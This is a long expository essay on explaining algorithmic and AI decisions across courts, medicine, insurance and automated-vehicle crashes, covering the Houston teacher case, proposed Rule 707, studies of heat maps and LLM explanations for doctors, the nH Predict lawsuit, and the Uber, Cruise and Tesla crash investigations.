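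Under the precedents that bound the court, a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. Houston's teachers received their scores and some general information about the method. SAS kept the equations and code secret even from the district, so neither the teachers nor their employer could redo the calculation.

Smith compared this with an earlier case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the urine samples, and an appeals court held that the controllers had been entitled to have them tested independently. Smith treated replication as part of a fair hearing because an employee dismissed over a laboratory result or a computed score can't rebut it by argument. She has to repeat the test or calculation and see whether the result is the same.

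Checking the data would not have been enough, because each teacher's score depended on other teachers' scores. Suppose one teacher's pupils gain 12 points when the average is 10. If the district then corrects mistakes in other classes and the average rises to 11, her lead falls from 2 points to 1, although nothing about her own pupils has changed. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge considered this further evidence that the system was fragile.

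He did not order SAS to publish its formula. He reasoned that a company may keep its trade secrets, but a public agency should stop using a secret formula for such decisions if it can't give its employees due process while using it. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. It also agreed to pay $237,000 for legal fees and expenses, according to the teachers' union AFT.

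The Houston teachers therefore had a stronger claim to check a score than Loomis did, even though he went to prison. This is partly because the Wisconsin court treated his score as one factor among several, while Houston could dismiss teachers largely because of their scores. Still, it seems odd that access to the formula mattered less in a prison case. The two courts belong to different systems, and neither has to follow the other's ruling.

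### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American judges already screen expert testimony for reliability. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. If an expert relies on AI, the court can examine the AI under this rule. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a technician runs a facial recognition system and tells the jury its result, because the technician offers no expert opinion.

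A committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party presents without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

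Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny.

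Some opponents of the proposed rule saw no problem yet for it to solve. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to present a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Others, including the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, found the wording overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence, the opposite of its intended effect. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered a similar objection in a comment letter that Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes. She pointed out that parties can already present AI evidence without an expert, so the rule would not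 give them a new way to do so.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, courts should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but a party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate. Courts would also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to the system, an issue similar to the one in *Pickett*, and whether anyone can reproduce its output, which is similar to the dispute in Houston.

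The committee did not send the redraft out for comment because it wanted technical experts to examine it first. Lawyers for Civil Justice reports in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

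In a forthcoming article (abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin suggests using the hearsay rules instead. A witness generally can't testify about what another person told them outside court. Bellin would extend this to what an AI system told them, so a police officer could not simply report that ChatGPT had named the culprit. The exceptions to the hearsay rule would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

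Even if Rule 707 had been in effect, it would have changed little for the people in this section. The federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing or parole hearings, and the Houston teachers were challenging a personnel policy. An expert normally presents DNA results to the jury, and Rule 702 already covers expert testimony.

### Trust and appeals in the Dublin experiment

Courts that use AI have another reason to explain it, since explanations may make litigants more willing to accept the result. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, describes a test of this by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached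 its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

On a scale from one to seven, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read about the process, and to 4.33 among those who read about their own result. The researchers attribute the change mainly to a sense that the court had treated people with respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

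The experiment varied the type of explanation. The release describes the court decision as imaginary and mentions no group that received a false or misleading explanation. The results therefore show how people respond to a plausible explanation, and give no reason to think a faithful one would do better. A court or a software company could presumably get much of the same effect with a well-written but wrong explanation.

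Fewer appeals are a good thing if the rulings were correct, because litigants save money and courts save time. But if COMPAS had used a wrong answer, as in Rodríguez's case, a respectful explanation that left the answer out might persuade someone to give up a challenge they would have won. A more informative experiment would include both correct and incorrect rulings, pair each with faithful and unfaithful explanations, and measure whether people appeal more often when the ruling is wrong. Evidence from real cases is also missing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of what happened to individuals after an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases.

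## Explanations shown to doctors and reasons given to patients

A doctor can read an AI's explanation before deciding whether to follow its recommendation, whereas a borrower or a defendant usually reads one after the decision. To measure whether explanations help doctors reject bad recommendations, researchers show doctors recommendations that are sometimes wrong, give explanations to only some of the doctors, and compare the results.

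### How a heat map is made

The usual explanation of a model's output on an X-ray or scan is a heat map, a coloured overlay that is brightest over the areas that contributed most to that output. One common method, Grad-CAM, relies on how an image-reading network processes the X-ray. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, and computes how strongly each of several hundred learned patterns appears in each cell. It then combines these strengths into a score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia.

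Grad-CAM first calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if pattern k were slightly stronger, averaged over the grid. This gives the pattern's weight, w(k). If A(k, c) is the strength of pattern k in cell c, then

heat(c) = max(0, Σ w(k) × A(k, c)),

where the sum runs over all the patterns. Suppose one pattern responds to hazy areas and has a weight of 2, and another responds to sharp edges and has a weight of −1. A cell with a haze strength of 3 and an edge strength of 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and looks bright. A cell with no haze and an edge strength of 2 gets −2, which the formula turns into 0, so evidence against pneumonia disappears from the map. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray. On a film 35 cm wide, each of the seven columns covers 5 cm.

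The map shows where the model found something, but not what. A bright patch over the lower lung could reflect the haziness of pneumonia, a rib, the edge of the heart or a wire across the chest. The model's learned patterns have no names, so even the developer can't look up which of these made the patch bright.

### The Jabbour experiment

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps on 457 American clinicians who treat hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, they were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states. Each read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

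The clinicians saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline. In most of the others, they saw a model's estimate for each diagnosis. Some estimates came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps over the patients' chest X-rays.

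At baseline, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Estimates only | Estimates and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps made little difference to either. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2 points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped modestly, but not enough to undo all the harm from the biased models.

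The heat maps seem to have failed despite being faithful to the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to recognise the bias, a clinician had to realise that a bright patch over bone meant the model was judging the patient's age and using it to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence such as "This model rates everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia" might have worked better, but someone would first have had to discover the bias.

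### Later experiments with images and words

In most later experiments, too, explanations did little to protect doctors from wrong recommendations. Heat maps also add little when the AI is generally right. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to be statistically significant.

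Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which might be less vague than a bright patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

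| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control group, in points | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% for the first choice |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

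(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to recognise the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the ranked list, which seems to have discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so their advantage over that group must have come from something else. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it was right slightly more often, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow its correct diagnoses.

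Errors in the reasoning also made little difference. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it in 91% of cases if the reasoning was correct and in 94% if it contained errors. This is consistent with the reasoning reassuring radiologists without their checking it closely. The numbers are small, however, since step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The experiment did not test whether the written reasoning matched how GPT-4 had reached its answer, which is a separate problem with language models.

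*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, from October 2025, comes closer to Jabbour's result. Lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, identify rare blood diseases. When the models gave biased answers, much of that benefit disappeared, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

One reason may be that a recommendation is hard to ignore once a doctor has seen it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of October 2026, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Researchers call this automation bias. The radiologists had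 first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably increased their trust.

Doctors may also pay little attention to explanations when they most need them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but they did not look noticeably longer at the explanations for the unsafe ones.

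### How explanations exposed faulty COVID-19 detectors

Explanations have been more useful to people who test models. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such models in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). The X-rays of infected patients had typically come from different collections than those of everyone else, so a model could use any difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering on the film, to tell who was infected.

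Heat maps suggested that the models relied partly on such differences, with bright areas outside the lungs, including over text markers and at the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second network to alter X-rays until they looked like the opposite class, which showed what kinds of change mattered as well as where. Some of the changes were to the markers and the patient's position. As one would expect, the models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

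Unlike Jabbour's clinicians, DeGrave and his co-authors could compare maps from many patients, check what the maps suggested with a second method, and work without a patient waiting. Comparing the maps let them see that a bright corner, which might seem like a quirk in one image, was part of a pattern. A developer who finds such a fault in a model can correct it for every future patient, while a doctor who notices it may protect only the patient they are treating.

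### Validation or explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual recommendations. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model's output but not which feature of that area mattered, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for themselves. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a hazy lung assumes that the haze affected the output. The explanation then makes the recommendation more convincing without making it safer.

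Ghassemi and her co-authors would rather have developers test models thoroughly on patients from many hospitals and groups. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it worked, because they knew from experience and trials what it did. Ghassemi and her co-authors still think explanations are useful for finding faults and auditing systems, as in the COVID-19 study.

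DeGrave and his co-authors had already pointed out that validation alone can miss a shortcut, because the shortcut may also work in a new hospital. Suppose hospitals generally X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model that recognises portable X-rays might appear to detect severe pneumonia in every hospital that tests it, then fail when one of them starts using portable machines for everyone. An explanation could reveal the shortcut before the practice changed. DeGrave and his co-authors therefore wanted developers to use explanation methods to examine models before hospitals use them.

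Rudin's interpretable models would need no separate explanation, but they are easier to build for a table of blood results than for an X-ray. The objection from Pickett's case also applies here, because validation measures average performance and a doctor needs to know whether the model is right about a particular patient. This is a real limitation of validation, but the experiments give little reason to think current explanations overcome it.

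The evidence so far favours Ghassemi and colleagues on what to show doctors, and DeGrave and colleagues on what developers should do first. Validation should also include the doctor, because a trial that measures only the model's accuracy won't show how many of its errors doctors catch.

### Independent review in American device law

American law nevertheless gives great weight to a doctor's ability to review a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and many devices need its permission before sale. Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

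- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

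The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, describes how the agency interprets these conditions. Under the first, software that interprets an X-ray remains a device however good its explanations are. The fourth matters most for software that works from text. The FDA gives the example of a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. A language model used as in the study of blood diseases might therefore not be regulated if it met the other conditions.

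The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by stating in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how it broadly works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations apply even if the method is complex or secret. Much of what they cover is information about validation, which Ghassemi and her co-authors would also want doctors to have. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from an explanation of how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, but it sets no test for whether that explanation is faithful.

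Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that estimates someone's future risk of a heart attack from ordinary test results may be exempt, while one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January revision, notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

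The condition depends on what the developer intends, and the FDA expects usability testing only in some cases, so a developer could follow every recommendation without showing that doctors ever reject a bad suggestion. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had no time limit, yet even those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses. It seems reasonable to make the exemption depend on an experiment that tests whether doctors reject planted errors, at least for software whose mistakes could seriously hurt someone.

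### Who ended the coverage: nH Predict

An insurer's explanation to a patient may also depend on a doctor's review. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that software called nH Predict had decided when their coverage would end.

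The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the federal health benefits for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

UnitedHealth Group responds in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, the company says, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The company describes the software as a planning tool that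 helps staff arrange home care or equipment before a patient leaves.

The same filing says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay, though they have the final say over the dates. The software could therefore influence a denial even if a doctor made it independently. Suppose it predicts a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A doctor may then apply Medicare's criteria correctly and end coverage that day, whereas a later review would have given the patient another week. "A doctor decided" would be true, but it would omit why the doctor reviewed the case that day.

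Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the reporting is correct, it is stronger evidence against the company than anything in the software's code, because coordinators would have had a reason to treat a prediction as a limit. As with Uber's review team in Kraków, the question is how free staff were to depart from the software.

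Other widely quoted figures are weaker evidence. The "90% error rate" attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If each of 10,000 patients had one denial, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff and software arrived together, so the increase does not show which caused it.

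In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients continue with claims for breach of contract because the plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether this explanation of the procedure was accurate, but not whether the patients needed more care.

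This affects what evidence the patients can get. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and how its policies changed from 2017 onwards. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the software. Pickett's lawyers needed the code because they doubted a program's result, whereas these patients mainly need to show what people did with nH Predict's results. Staff incentives and records from before and after 2019 are better evidence of that than the code.

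Patients usually receive very little explanation when their coverage ends. According to UnitedHealth Group, the nursing facility gives them a notice that coverage is ending, and Medicare's rules provide for a detailed explanation only if they appeal. A refused borrower can learn the principal reasons without appealing. Patients must decide whether to appeal without the information they need to judge whether it is worthwhile, which may be one reason so few do.

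The case is still some way from trial, and the court has not yet ruled on whether doctors or software ended the patients' coverage. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 it allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients had opposed this defence, which relies on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. They claim, among other things, that they overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review by doctors. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the patients had until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, the court extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others.

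## Finding out why an automated vehicle crashed

The patients suing UnitedHealth must work out from staff records what part software played in ending their coverage. Crash investigators often have better evidence, because an automated car can record its speed, what its sensors detected and how its software responded, several times a second. But the company that built the system usually holds those records, and it may become a defendant. In three American crashes, the explanation depended heavily on who could read the records and who chose what to report.

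### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo SUV driving itself, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

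| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
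| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

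The software detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions. If a person moves 1.5 metres to the right in one second, software can use those two positions to predict that she will move another 3 metres in the next two seconds. If it changes her classification in between, it loses the first position and cannot calculate her speed. After each change, Uber's software treated Herzberg as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It also was not designed to account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk.

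Uber's limits on braking explain the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), and its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.5 metres per second squared (v²/2d, where v is speed and d is distance). The car could have managed about 9 on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7. When braking at the cap could not prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce its severity. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the software gave Vasquez no warning during that second.

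Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain supported the result.

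### Checking the operator's account

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She told federal investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the software. The NTSB could compare her account with evidence from several sources:

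| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Where was she looking? | Camera facing the driver | Down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact |
| Was she using the tablet? | The tablet's log | No alerts or entries near the time of the crash |
| Was she using her phone? | Streaming companies' records, obtained by the police | Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip |
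| Could she have seen Herzberg? | Police test at the site under the same lighting | From 637 feet before the impact site, an officer in the SUV could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle |

The last test mattered because Herzberg first appears in the dashcam video about two seconds before impact, which seems to support Vasquez. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better there than the video suggests, so a genuine recording could have supported a false explanation. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

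Investigators also compared Uber's data on the car's movements with records from Volvo's own control units, and the two agreed. They could not check the classifications this way, because Volvo's detection system was off and had recorded nothing. That part of the explanation depends on data that Uber supplied, although the data was unfavorable to the company.

### How the investigators divided the blame

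In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to guard against operators becoming complacent as contributing causes. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing were also factors.

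About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. An Arizona prosecutor nevertheless found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, as Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

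The statement of probable cause does not mention the discarded positions. A court deciding whether to punish Vasquez had little use for that detail, but Uber's engineers needed to know about it. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

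### What Cruise told regulators

In Tempe, Uber supplied data, and independent investigators wrote the explanation. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, gave the first explanation of a crash involving one of its driverless taxis in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

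The engineering firm Exponent later found several faults behind the dragging, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera captured the woman's legs and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track her. The taxi also did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Cruise adds that the car had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact.

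More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, according to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The employees who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or completely, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They showed journalists a video that ended just before the taxi hit the woman.

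Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 11 October and first included it on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, but that did not make up for the misleading description. Prosecutors still treated the first report as a false record, and Cruise admitted the offence, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

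California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Employees say that San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video on 3 October and discussed the dragging. If so, Cruise probably had no general plan to hide the dragging, but that does not explain why two written reports left it out.

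Cruise paid three penalties:

- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under an agreement of September 2024.
- A $500,000 criminal fine, announced in November 2024, under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.
- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, or $7,500 for each of 15 days without a full account, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* reports. A Cruise official had telephoned the commission the day after the crash without mentioning the dragging, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*.

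Cruise was right that the Nissan had caused the first collision, but it left out the part of the crash for which its own software was responsible.

### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

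After a crash, a Tesla normally compresses the relevant data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, began asking for the data and video in May 2023. Tesla says it searched its servers using two identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one.

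In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted it had had the data all along. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding other logs, which they said would prove that the car's radar had detected the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact at the car's speed.

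The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective, but she refused in April 2025. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld evidence or tried to destroy it, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Electrek (2025), which is highly critical of Tesla, draws on the later trial to argue that the company misled the police and the plaintiffs for years. It reports that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. This explains why the data were hard for outsiders to get, but it doesn't show that anyone at Tesla knew where the snapshot was.

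In October 2025, a Florida state court ruled more harshly in a separate case, finding that Tesla had wilfully disobeyed orders to produce evidence (CleanTechnica, 2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* mistakenly attributes this ruling to *Benavides*.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla objected that McGee had accepted responsibility "from day one" (Michigan Public, 2025). McGee's admission does not rule out a fault in the car, and the jury's division of responsibility allows for both driver error and a fault in the car.

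Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

### What logs cannot show

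The snapshot and the Tempe data could contradict people's accounts in a way that Cruise's written reports could not. A recorder stores whatever it was designed to store, including facts that later embarrass its designers, whereas a company writing a report chooses where the account begins and ends. But someone still has to preserve, find and interpret the data, and no log could show how far McGee had trusted Autopilot to stop the car.

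The Tempe investigators could find the discarded positions because each stage of Uber's software left readable entries such as "bicycle" or "left lane". Some newer systems use neural networks that turn camera images into driving commands much more directly. In the simplest design, a single network takes in the images and sets the steering and brakes. Its log could contain every image, every command and millions of intermediate numbers without any entry that means "bicycle". If the car hit a cyclist without braking, the log would not show whether the network had missed her, misjudged her path or detected her and given her too little weight.

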